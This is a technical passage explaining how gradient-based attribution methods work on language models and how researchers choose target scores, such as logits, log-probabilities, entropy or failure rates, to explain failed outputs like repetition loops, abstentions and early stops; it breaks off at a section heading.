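# Gradient-Based Attribution and Failed or Degenerate Model Outputs

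## How gradient attribution works and what counts as a failed output

Gradient-based attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a neural network did with a particular input. Each method takes one number the network computed, such as the score of one word in a language model's output, and uses derivatives to divide the credit for it among parts of the input or internal parts of the network. Researchers first developed these methods largely for image classifiers, where the number is nearly always the score of a class. Researchers now also use them on language models, mostly to find out why a model produced one word and not another.

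Many language model failures cannot be traced to a single word. A model can repeat a sentence until an external limit stops it, end its answer before the first word, or reply that it does not know. Whether gradients can explain anything about such outputs depends on how the model generates text and what the attribution methods compute.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list, the vocabulary. The first layer swaps each token for its embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned in training. The later layers rework these lists, and in most current models they form a transformer, a network in which each position in the text draws information from earlier positions through a mechanism known as attention. What comes out at the last position is a hidden vector, h. In the notation of *Why is Your Language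 Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), an unembedding matrix U then turns h into logits, Uh, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(v) = exp(z(v)) / Σ exp(z(w))

Here z(v) is the logit of token v, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with logits 4, 2 and 1, their exponentials would be about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and their probabilities about 84%, 11% and 4%. Only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 14, 12 and 11 would give the same probabilities. A token whose logit is one higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and a token whose logit is two higher is about 7.4 times as probable.

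The network outputs these probabilities, and a decoding rule outside the network picks the token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program then adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the rule picks the stop token, which ends the answer, or the program reaches a length limit. The stop token is in the vocabulary like any other token, so it has a logit and a probability at every step, including those where the answer continues. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

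This procedure creates a difficulty for attribution that a classifier does not have. Nguyen (2026) points out in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that a classifier has one output to explain, whereas each token that a language model generates is first an output and then an input to all later steps. Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short factual questions by explaining each answer token in turn. The model's own earlier answer tokens received 29% of the attribution, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the fixed tokens of the chat format 36%. These answers were at most 16 tokens long. In an output of several thousand tokens, the model's own text makes up a far larger part of the input, so the split could be quite different.

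The gradient also does not pass through the choice of a token, because picking the largest of several scores is a discrete step with no useful slope. A gradient taken at step 400 therefore runs back through the network to the embeddings of the tokens already in the text, but not through the 399 earlier choices that produced the generated ones. Those tokens are fixed inputs in the calculation, even if they contributed to the failure.

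### From slopes to attributions

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define an attribution as a list with one entry per input feature, where each entry is that feature's contribution to the prediction, relative to some baseline input. Write f for the number under explanation, the attribution target, and x₁ to xₙ for the inputs. The simplest candidate for a score is the plain gradient:

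∂f/∂xᵢ

The partial derivative of the model's output f with respect to an input xᵢ gives the rate at which f changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Text tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed slightly. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) describes how Captum, an open-source attribution library, usually handles this. It takes gradients at the token embeddings, which are continuous, and then combines the values for each embedding's coordinates into one score per token.

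Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the value of the input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

The idea comes from linear models, where people have long multiplied each coefficient by its feature's value to see what drove a prediction. Sundararajan and his co-authors regard the gradient as the natural counterpart of the coefficient in a deep network. Take the linear model f = 3a − 2b, with a = 2 and b = 1. The gradient is 3 for a and −2 for b. Gradient × input therefore gives 6 for a and −2 for b, meaning that a raised the output by 6 and b lowered it by 2. The two values sum to the output, 4.

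The plain gradient and gradient × input can rank the same inputs in opposite orders without either being wrong. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a model of two investments, in which future capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an extra euro adds far more capital in the second investment. But with, say, 100,000 euros in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, so most of the capital comes from the first. Someone debugging a model may want the gradient to find which small change would shift the output, or gradient × input to find how much each input contributed to it.

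Language models are not linear, so their gradient × input scores need not add up to the output. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes gradient-based attribution as a first-order Taylor expansion, which approximates the model with a straight line near the actual input. For example, attention multiplies weights by values, and a simple product of this kind is f = a · b. If a = 2 and b = 3, the output is 6. The gradient is 3 for a and 2 for b, so gradient × input gives 6 to each, and the total is 12, twice the output.

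Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, corrects this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′ to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the product example with a baseline of zero, the gradient for a is 3α at each point on the path, which averages to 1.5. Multiplied by a = 2, that gives 3. For b the average gradient is 1, which multiplied by b = 3 also gives 3. The two attributions now sum to 6. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Averaging along the path also helps because the gradient can be zero at the input itself even where the input matters. Sundararajan and colleagues say the method needs 20 to 300 passes, so it takes more computing time than gradient × input, which needs one.

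The result also depends on the baseline. In the linear example, a baseline of zero gives 6 and −2 again, because the slope is the same everywhere. With the baseline a = 1, b = 1, Integrated Gradients gives 3 to a and 0 to b. The total is 3, which is the change in f from 1 at the baseline to 4 at the input. A black picture is a fairly natural neutral baseline for images, but text has no equally obvious choice. Bau Lab's course notes, *Week 7*, list zero embeddings, padding tokens, mask tokens, average embeddings and random text as candidates, and warn that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

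Completeness is guaranteed only for functions that are smooth enough, and some language models are not. Nguyen tested it on a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The model kept switching sub-networks along the path from baseline to input, and each switch changed the output in a way the gradient did not capture. The median gap between the sum of the attributions and the score change was 56% of that change with 20 steps along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen held the choice of sub-networks fixed, the gap fell steadily from 37% with 50 steps to 17% with 200. The ranking of tokens was still informative, since deleting them in order of attribution lowered the score faster than deleting them in random order for 91% of the targets. Attributions that don't sum to the score change can therefore still rank tokens usefully, but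 their scores should not be read as exact shares of that change.

### Two relatives of the gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the target's score at the output and distributes it backward layer by layer, giving each unit a share proportional to its contribution in the forward pass. This amounts to a backward pass with modified rules. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version equals gradient × input with the slope at each nonlinear unit replaced by the ratio of the unit's output to its input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules for transformers that hold the attention weights and the normalisation layers' scaling factor constant. Under these rules, the token scores sum to the logit, except for the part absorbed by the model's bias terms.

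Attribution patching applies to a model's internal parts rather than its input. It estimates the result of activation patching, an experiment in which a researcher copies an internal value from one run into another and measures how the target f changes. The estimate is the difference between the two values times the gradient, (a′ − a) · ∂f/∂a, where a is the original value and a′ is the value that replaces it.

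Researchers estimate the effect of each part of a model, rather than measure it, to save compute. Activation patching needs a separate run for every part, and Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron positions for a 1,024-token prompt in the 2022 model Chinchilla 70B. Attribution patching covers all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. But it relies on the same straight-line assumption that failed on the product above, and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes that the errors can be large because the estimate misses the curvature of the model's response.

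### Every method starts from one number

In all these formulas, f is a single number. Its derivative with respect to n inputs is a list of n slopes, which a researcher can read as n scores. The derivative of all the logits at once is a table with a row for every token in the vocabulary. To get one score per input from that table, a researcher has to weight the rows, which amounts to choosing a weighted sum of the logits as the number to explain.

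Published definitions include this choice of target. Kramár and colleagues require a metric that turns the full set of logits into one value, and Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, require a scalar score, such as the log-probability of a target token or the difference between two logits. According to Miglani and colleagues, Captum by default explains the sequence that the model was most likely to generate. Users can instead supply a different string, whose tokens' log-probabilities are summed to give the target, or write their own function, such as the entropy of the distribution, which measures how evenly the probability is spread. These targets can give different rankings of the same input tokens.

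Even when an answer is plainly wrong, a good target for attribution can be hard to find. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small Qwen3 models on tests of instruction following, agentic work, mathematics and coding. For each failure, they looked for the earliest token at which the answer went wrong and an alternative token that would have corrected it. They also required the wrong token's logit to exceed the alternative's by more than one, which ruled out near-ties. Only about one in five of these ordinary benchmark errors met the conditions and yielded a clean pair of tokens to compare, with rates ranging from 17% on agentic tasks to 41% in mathematics. The conditions were deliberately strict, and many of the excluded failures must still have contained a wrong token whose logit a researcher could explain.

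### Sorting failed outputs by what they offer

An output has failed if it did not do what the user or the test required, and there may be no sign of that failure inside the model. The decoding rule may also be partly responsible. In *MIXCE*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) adopt an existing definition of degenerate text as bland, incoherent or stuck in repetitive loops. They observe that plain sampling tends to produce incoherent text, while greedy decoding often produces loops. The gradient passes through the network but not through the decoding rule, so gradient attribution cannot show how much the rule contributed to a failure.

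Gradient methods can be applied to a language model even when its reply is empty. Softmax is strictly positive, as Zhang and colleagues note, so every token in the vocabulary gets some probability at every step. Where the user sees a blank line, the model computed a full set of logits, and each of them has a gradient. "No clear output" therefore usually means that there is no obvious number to represent the failure. The table sorts common failures by the numbers available for attribution.

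| Failed output | Number at hand | What that number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A definite wrong answer | The wrong token's logit, or its lead over the right token | Little if one token settles the answer; a long answer may have no such token |
| A repetition loop | The logit of any repeated token | The repetition itself, which extends over many steps |
| An immediate stop | The stop token's logit at the first position | The words that should have come instead |
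| An abstention ("I don't know") | The log-probability of the phrase, or the logit of its first token | The missing answer, and whether the model could have given it |
| A flat, undecided distribution | The entropy, or the gap between the leading tokens | Any particular token to blame |
| A run cut off by a length limit | The stop token's logit at each step | The point at which the answer should have ended |
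| A numerical failure (NaN) | None | Everything, since the logits are undefined |

An immediate stop is easier to pin down than most failed essays because one token was chosen at one position. An abstention is harder because a model can decline in many ways. "I don't know" and "There is not enough information" begin with different tokens, and the logit of "I" at the start of a reply also reflects every other sentence that could begin with that word.

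A flat distribution causes a different problem. Suppose the three tokens from the earlier example had logits of 1.1, 1.0 and 0.9. Their probabilities would be about 37%, 33% and 30%, and greedy decoding would pick the first. The gradient of that token's logit is well defined and may be large. But it shows what raised the logit to 1.1, when what needs explaining is why no logit rose well above the others.

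A run that reaches its limit after 4,000 tokens has 4,000 stop-token logits, one for each step at which the model continued the answer. Most of these logits don't indicate a problem, since the model also chooses another token over the stop token at nearly every step of a good long answer. The surrounding program cuts off the output, and no logit reflects that cutoff.

Only the numerical failure leaves a gradient method with no usable values. A computer stores NaN ("not a number") when a calculation has no defined result, such as infinity minus infinity. Almost any arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. Once a NaN reaches the logits, softmax no longer produces a distribution, and the backward pass also returns NaNs. The practical response is ordinary debugging, which means tracing back through the forward pass to find the first operation whose result was undefined.

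## Choosing a number that stands for the failure

A researcher who wants to explain a failed run can choose among several numbers, mainly the score of one token, the log-probability of the whole answer, the entropy of the next-token distribution and the share of sampled answers that fail. Each measures something different about the run, and even two scores of the same token can lead to different explanations.

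### Three scores for one token

Suppose a run went wrong at one identifiable token, v. Its logit, log-probability and probability are all reasonable targets. At any given step they put the vocabulary in the same order, since a token with a higher logit also has a higher probability. But their gradients with respect to an input xᵢ differ:

logit: ∂z(v)/∂xᵢ

log-probability: ∂z(v)/∂xᵢ − Σ p(w) · ∂z(w)/∂xᵢ

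probability: p(v) · [∂z(v)/∂xᵢ − Σ p(w) · ∂z(w)/∂xᵢ]

The sum over the vocabulary is the average slope of all the logits, weighted by probability. In the earlier three-token example with logits 4, 2 and 1, suppose that increasing one input raises the first logit at a rate of 1 and the second at a rate of 3, and leaves the third unchanged. The gradient of the first token's logit is 1, so the input seems to support that token. But the weighted average slope is about 1.19, so the gradient of the token's log-probability is about −0.19. Increasing the input makes the first token less likely because it raises the second token's logit faster.

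The gradient of a wrong token's logit shows what raised that token's own score, while the gradient of its log-probability shows what made it likely compared with every other token. The log-probability is usually closer to what people mean when they ask why a model wrote a word, because an input that raises every logit equally cannot affect the choice. If only one alternative matters, a researcher can instead subtract its logit from the wrong token's logit and take the gradient of the difference.

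Nguyen tested how much the choice of score matters, using OLMoE-1B-7B, a small mixture-of-experts model, and the same 120 questions from the Natural Questions Open dataset. Nguyen explained the model's answer tokens using Integrated Gradients with a baseline of all-zero embeddings, and changed only the score. The table shows how closely the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means unrelated ones.

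| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

Integrated Gradients adds up slopes along a path, which helps explain the low figure for log-probability and probability. The gradients of these two targets differ only by the factor p(v). At a single point this factor is the same for every input, so plain gradients would rank the prompt tokens identically. But p(v) changes along the path, and the probability target gives more weight to the parts where the token is already likely. Some of the disagreement could also be numerical error, since the switching between experts makes Integrated Gradients unreliable on this model.

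### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen concludes that attribution scores for a generative model have no fixed meaning until the researcher states what they explain. Nguyen calls the full statement an Attribution Contract, and the initials of its five parts spell SCOPE: the score (S), what stays fixed during the calculation (C, for conditioning), the output to explain (O), the process that generated it (P), and the features eligible for credit (E). The process is included because some language models do not write from left to right. Diffusion models refine a whole sequence over many steps, so a researcher can also ask which step settled the answer.

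Nguyen gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit for "noir", most of it goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". A researcher could also attribute the whole French sentence to the prompt. All three attributions are valid for the same model, text and method.

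A fixed token stays in the input at its real value but cannot receive credit. In Integrated Gradients, the token's own embedding serves as its baseline, so it does not change along the path. When Nguyen fixed the model's earlier answer tokens in this way, the new ranking of the prompt tokens had a correlation of only 0.63 with the old one, and the top five tokens overlapped by 56%. Fixing the answer tokens therefore changes which parts of the prompt seem important, in addition to shifting the answer tokens' share of the credit to the prompt.

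Nguyen calls a common misreading of such results the self-attribution fallacy. Suppose a model's summary of a document includes a fact that isn't in the document. A developer runs attribution on the invented word, letting both the document and the preceding words of the summary receive credit. Most of the credit goes to the summary, and the developer concludes that the document played no part. But the result only shows which tokens helped predict the invented word. To find out which passage of the document contributed, the developer has to hold the summary fixed and let only the document receive credit. The two analyses can lead to different repairs, one to the model's decoding and the other to a passage in the source. The mistake is easy to make even with short outputs, since in Nguyen's test the model's own tokens received slightly more of the attribution than the question did.

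Holding the summary fixed also has a drawback, because the calculation leaves out influence that runs through earlier words in the summary. If a passage misled the model ten words earlier, much of its influence runs through those ten words. An explanation of the whole answer includes those earlier steps.

### Scoring the whole answer

The usual target for a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities:

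log p(y | x) = Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer and yₜ is its token at step t. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei et al., 2024) divides the sum by the number of tokens in the answer. This makes answers of different lengths comparable but does not change the ranking of the input tokens for a given answer.

The calculation scores a stored text without generating a new one. *DeltaTrace* (2026), for example, describes a method for reasoning models that masks chosen prompt tokens, runs the model again on the same stored response, and divides the change in score among the masked tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) also keeps the response fixed but varies one prompt token over the vocabulary. Such methods show what made this exact text likely, but they do not show whether the model would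 otherwise have succeeded or would have failed in different words.

This matters for failed runs because a model that cannot solve a problem may have thousands of possible wrong answers, each with a tiny probability. If every token of a 100-token answer had a probability of 90%, the whole answer would have a probability of about 0.003%. A change to the prompt that made this answer half as likely might only make other wrong answers more likely. The sum also counts every token's log-probability equally, so a harmless opening sentence can influence the result as much as the sentence with the mistake.

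The sum is calculated the same way whether the answer is right or wrong. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) used it to compare what drove a model's answers with what drove its explanations of them, across more than 85,000 answers to multiple-choice questions. For Llama 3.1 8B on one set of commonsense questions, the average rank correlation between the two attributions was 0.186 when the answer was correct and 0.182 when it was wrong. The differences on the other datasets were also small and went in both directions. This is weak evidence about failures because the researchers did not look for the causes of errors, but nothing in the results suggests that wrong answers have a recognisable attribution pattern.

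Monteiro Paes and his co-authors also describe targets that involve new text. They change part of the prompt, let the model answer again, and measure how similar the new answer is to the original. Another wording of the same failure would then count as nearly the same output. This approach needs only the text, so it also works on models whose probabilities aren't available, but it relies on repeated changes to the prompt instead of gradients. On summarisation and question-answering tasks, some of these similarity measures gave explanations close to those based on log-probabilities.

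### Entropy and confidence

Entropy doesn't depend on any particular token or answer. Its formula is

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

and it is zero when the model is certain of the next token and highest when all tokens are equally likely. With natural logarithms, the distribution of 84%, 11% and 4% has an entropy of about 0.52. The nearly flat one of 37%, 33% and 30% has an entropy of 1.095, just below the maximum of 1.099 for three tokens. As *ARES* (2025) points out, entropy is a property of the distribution and not of the token that the decoding rule picked, so the same word can appear at a high-entropy step and at a low-entropy one.

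The gradient of the entropy shows what made the model uncertain at one step, which is useful if uncertainty was the problem. But entropy doesn't measure correctness, and it would stay the same if the right and wrong tokens swapped probabilities. A model can be confident and wrong, and it can also be uncertain at many harmless points where several words would work equally well.

Entropy's gradient also becomes less informative as the distribution flattens, because entropy is highest when the distribution is flat and the slope at a maximum is zero. Raising the top logit lowers the entropy at a rate of about 0.30 in the 84% example, but only about 0.03 in the nearly flat one. Entropy is therefore a poor target for the steps with the flattest distributions, which researchers would most want to use it to explain.

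*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two other targets for cases without a clear token. The method attributes d · h, the component of the hidden vector h along a chosen direction d, to the input tokens. Each input token's influence is the length of the gradient of d · h with respect to that token's embedding, which measures the largest effect that a small change of a given size to the embedding could have. If d is a token's row in the unembedding matrix U, the target is that token's logit.

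One of the new targets, Temperature Scope, uses the direction of h itself, so the number to explain is the length of h. Because the logits are Uh, lengthening h without changing its direction multiplies all the logits by the same factor. Doubling logits of 4, 2 and 1, for example, raises the top probability from 84% to 98%, so the length of h works as a measure of confidence. Liu and colleagues show that ranking inputs by their effect on this length is equivalent to ranking them by their effect on entropy, as long as the logits keep their relative sizes. A real change to the input usually changes the direction of h too, so the equivalence is only approximate.

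The other, Fisher Scope, is meant to cover the whole distribution. A natural choice would be the KL divergence, a measure of how much a distribution differs from the original one. But the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so its gradient at the actual input is always zero. Liu and colleagues turn to its curvature instead, which they calculate from the matrix

Uᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)U

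where p is the list of next-token probabilities. The matrix shows how strongly a small shift of h in each direction would change the distribution, and Fisher Scope uses the direction with the strongest effect. For Llama 3.2 1B, this one direction accounted for about 37% of the total sensitivity on average.

Liu and colleagues tested the targets by removing the tokens that each method ranked highest and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. They used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two tasks, predicting the last word of a story passage and the last word of a translation. The best of their methods significantly outperformed both gradient × input and Integrated Gradients in 10 of the 12 model-task combinations, but many of the margins were small. For Llama 3.2 1B on the story passages, where lower scores are better, Fisher Scope scored −1.32, gradient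 × input −1.28 and random removal −0.26. Integrated Gradients did clearly better on translation with Gemma-3 4B.

So the tokens that affect the whole distribution are often the ones that matter for the right word, which makes Fisher Scope useful when no candidate for the next token stands out. In one example, Llama 3.2 3B translates a line of Dante and spreads its probability over several phrasings. Fisher Scope gives a high score to the relevant phrase in the Italian, whereas a single-token target would explain one arbitrary phrasing. But the tests always measured the effect on a known correct word, so they don't show that either target can explain a failure. A developer could use Temperature Scope to find which parts of a prompt affected the model's confidence at a step where its confidence was low. The scores would not show whether a token raised or lowered that confidence, because the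 length of a gradient has no sign. They would also cover only one step, and high confidence is no evidence that the answer is right.

### The rate at which answers fail

None of these targets includes a definition of failure. A researcher can add one with a check, F(y), which returns 1 if the answer y fails and 0 if it passes. The check can be any program, such as a unit test for generated code or a search for repeated sentences. The failure rate is then the probability that a sampled answer fails:

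R(x) = Σ p(y | x) F(y)

The sum runs over every answer the model could give within the length limit, including those that the limit cuts off. F needs no gradient, because the check stays the same when the prompt changes and only the probabilities depend on x. Differentiating the sum gives

∇R = Σ F(y) ∇p(y | x)

The gradient of a logarithm is ∇log p = ∇p / p, so ∇p can be written as p ∇log p. This turns the sum into an average over sampled answers, written E:

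∇R = Σ p(y | x) F(y) ∇log p(y | x) = E[F(y) ∇log p(y | x)]

To estimate the gradient of the failure probability, a researcher samples N answers, runs the check on each, adds up the gradients of log p(y | x) for the answers that failed, and divides by N. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys this technique, called the score-function estimator. Reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good outputs, uses it to adjust a model's parameters. The same algebra works for the embeddings of a prompt.

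The failure rate avoids two of the problems with a stored answer. It covers every wording of the failure, and it accounts for the model's token choices even though no gradient passes through them. A change in the prompt shifts the probability of each possible choice, and ∇log p(y | x) includes those shifts.

Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the wrong one 20% of the time, and that increasing an input raises the wrong answer's logit, relative to the right answer's, at a rate of 1. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.8 for the wrong answer and −0.2 for the right one. Only the wrong answer counts as a failure, so the gradient of the failure rate is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Increasing the input by 0.1 would raise the failure rate by about 1.6 percentage points.

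Now suppose both answers fail. The gradient becomes 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0. It is zero for any number of answers if F(y) is 1 for all of them, because R(x) is then the sum of all the probabilities, which is 1 for every prompt. In practice, softmax gives every answer some probability, and for most tasks at least one possible answer would pass. The true gradient is therefore rarely exactly zero, but it can be far too small to detect from a sample.

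The estimate is also noisy. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) notes that the score-function estimator is correct on average under fairly general conditions but can vary widely from one sample to the next. A common way to reduce the noise is to subtract the sample's mean result, F̄:

(1/N) Σ (F(yᵢ) − F̄) ∇log p(yᵢ | x)

On average, subtracting F̄ multiplies the estimate by (N − 1)/N, a 1% reduction for 100 samples, and leaves its direction unchanged. But if all 100 samples fail, F̄ is 1 and every bracket is zero, so the estimate is zero for every prompt token. Without the subtraction, the estimate would usually be nonzero but almost entirely noise.

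A prompt can have an effect even when the estimate is zero. If 3% of a model's answers would pass, 100 samples would all fail about 5% of the time. If only 0.1% would pass, they would all fail about 90% of the time.

Evidence from training suggests that such samples are common. GRPO, a widely used training method, samples a group of answers to each problem and subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, so a group with identical rewards gives no reward gradient. *I-SDPO* (2026) calculates that with a pass rate of 10% and groups of 16, about 18.5% of groups would contain only failures. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports a run on mathematics problems with groups of 8 in which 58.77% of the 16,882 training steps had identical rewards, though this includes groups where every answer was correct. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), the share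 peaked at 85% during training.

Taking more samples does not always solve the problem. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes 190 mathematics problems on which a small Qwen model either failed all 512 attempts or succeeded in all of them. These papers concern gradients for a model's parameters, but an estimated gradient for the prompt would be zero for the same reason.

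One way around this is a graded check, where F returns a number such as the share of unit tests that an answer fails. Samples can then score differently even when none of them passes. The gradient would show what makes the failures worse, which may not be what makes them happen. Another option is to explain the logarithm of the pass rate. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the gradient of this logarithm is the average of ∇log p(y | x) over the successful answers alone. Using the logarithm gives hard problems more weight in training, but for a single prompt it only divides the gradient of the pass rate by the pass rate. The ranking of the prompt tokens therefore stays the same, and the estimate still needs at least one success.

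Under greedy decoding, the model gives the same answer to a prompt every time, so the failure rate R(x) is either 0 or 1. If the top token leads by a clear margin at every step, a tiny change to the prompt's embeddings cannot alter any choice, so R(x) stays constant and its gradient is zero. R(x) can change only where two tokens tie for the lead, and there it jumps between 0 and 1 and has no gradient.

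A researcher could get a usable gradient by sampling answers to the same prompt, but that would explain the failure rate under sampling rather than under greedy decoding. A prompt that always leads to a loop under greedy decoding may rarely do so when the model samples.

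## Where the gradient vanishes, cancels or misses the cause

The gradient can mislead even when the target is well chosen. It describes how the network responds to a tiny change, but a failure may depend on something that only a larger change would reveal. The gradient can be close to zero for an input that matters, two large contributions can cancel, and some steps in a model are discrete and have no gradient. Seven mechanisms can produce such results, and most of them also occur when the model answers correctly.

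### Predictions that are nearly certain or completely undecided

The log-probability of a token responds less and less to the token's own logit as the token becomes more probable:

∂ log p(v)/∂z(v) = 1 − p(v)

The slope of log p(v) with respect to v's logit is 1 − p(v), which is 0.5 at a probability of 50% and 0.001 at 99.9%. The same factor shrinks the gradient with respect to every input. For an input xᵢ, the gradient is 1 − p(v) times the difference between two slopes with respect to xᵢ, that of v's logit and the probability-weighted average for the other tokens' logits.

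At a single step, shrinking every gradient by the same factor does little harm because it leaves the ranking of the inputs unchanged. But when the gradient is taken of the summed log-probability of a whole answer, a token with 50% probability contributes about 500 times as much as one with 99.9%, other things being equal. A mistake the model made with full confidence therefore hardly affects the attribution.

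Gradient × input also understates how much a confident prediction depends on its inputs. Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, and an input x equals the first token's logit minus the second's. When x is 6.9, the first token has a probability of 99.9%, and gradient × input gives x a score of 6.9 × 0.001, or about 0.007. Reducing x to zero would lower the token's log-probability from −0.001 to −0.693, a change about 100 times as large as that score. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the full 0.692, because its path includes points where the two logits are close and the gradient is larger.

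The raw logit avoids this problem because its slope with respect to itself is 1 at any probability, and the difference between two logits avoids it because it involves no softmax. Rounding can worsen the problem for the other targets. Nguyen ran OLMoE in bfloat16, a compact number format whose largest value below 1 is about 0.996. A probability of 99.9% stored in this format would round to exactly 1, and a slope calculated as 1 − p would be zero. Well-written software avoids this by doing the calculation in higher precision.

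Entropy has the opposite weakness. Its slope with respect to a logit is

∂H/∂z(v) = −p(v) · (log p(v) + H)

If all n tokens are equally likely, log p(v) is −log n and H is log n, so they cancel and the slope is zero for every token. This is why the entropy gradient was nearly zero in the earlier example with probabilities of 37%, 33% and 30%. The gradient also approaches zero when one token takes nearly all the probability, because log p(v) for that token and H both approach zero. With two tokens, the slope is steepest when the more likely token has about 82% of the probability.

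When the gradient of entropy is zero, a different input could still have made the model favor one token. If two tokens are tied, the gradient is zero, but raising one token's logit by 3 lowers the entropy from 0.69 to 0.19. This problem is specific to entropy as a target. Even in a perfectly flat distribution over 50,000 tokens, the slope of any token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 0.99998.

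### Units on a flat stretch

Saturation also happens inside the network. Many networks use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A standard example is f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises with x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input assigns x an attribution of 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

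With a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope, 0.5, by x = 2 to get 1, which is the whole change in the output. With a baseline of 1.5, it would give 0 because the output is the same at both ends of the path. Averaging along a path therefore helps only if the baseline is outside the flat region.

Attention can saturate too. For each position in the text, the model compares a list of numbers called a query with a list called a key at every position it can attend to. An attention score measures how closely the two match. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the position receives a weighted average of the contents of those positions, called values.

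If one attention score leads the rest by 6.9, its weight is 99.9% and the slope of that weight with respect to the score is about 0.001. If a researcher patches in a key from another prompt and the score then trails by 6.9, the weight falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, a change of −0.998. Attribution patching multiplies the change in the score, −13.8, by the slope and predicts a change of about −0.014.

Kramár and colleagues found many such misses among the queries and keys of Pythia-12B, an open language model. On one prompt, the model had to name Spain as the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement values came from a prompt about Beijing and China. Their improved method, AtP\*, calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. In the earlier example, it would start from the true change of −0.998. Correcting all queries and keys takes less compute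 than two extra forward passes, and on the Barcelona prompt it accounted for most of the improvement in finding important attention parts. The correction applies only to the softmax in attention, so the method can still miss a saturated unit elsewhere.

A more general proposal is to use curvature, the rate at which the slope itself changes. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, give each input token the score

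M · (βS + γI)

M is the token's share of the attention flow that reaches the predicted position. S measures the curvature of the target's log-probability with respect to the token's embedding, and I is the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the token. The weights β and γ both default to 0.5.

Curvature can reveal influence where the slope is zero, as Pramanik and colleagues argue, but on a flat stretch the curvature is often close to zero too. One of their examples, log(1 + eˣ), is almost flat when x is far below zero. At x = −10, the slope and the curvature are both about 0.000045. Raising x to 0 increases the function by 0.693, but the slope alone predicts an increase of 0.0005, and the slope and curvature together predict about 0.003. The ReLU example has no curvature at all at x = 2. In such cases only the third term, I, which comes from masking a token and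 running the model again, can capture the effect.

HETA nevertheless did far better than its competitors in the published tests. One test used prompts in which distracting sentences separate two related words, such as "Japan" and "Tokyo". The score measures how much perturbing the input in line with the attributions changes the model's predictions. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3, compared with 2.05 for the next best method and 1.87 for Integrated Gradients. However, the test favours HETA because one of its terms, I, already measures how the predictions change when a token is missing.

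A second test used 2,000 passages that joined part of a story to a scientific text containing the answer to a question. The score was the credit given to the relevant words in the scientific text minus the credit given to the story. HETA scored 4.80 with GPT-J, and Integrated Gradients scored −0.34. The definition suggests that each method's credits are nonnegative and sum to one, which would limit the score to at most 1. The published values must therefore be on some other scale, and only their order is safe to use.

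Removing any one of HETA's three components lowered its scores, so curvature seems to help on ordinary text. But calculating it takes more time and memory, especially on long inputs. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the researchers calculated curvature only in the last six layers. The extra time and memory matter for a failed run of several thousand tokens, where a developer may need to explain many steps.

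### Contributions that cancel

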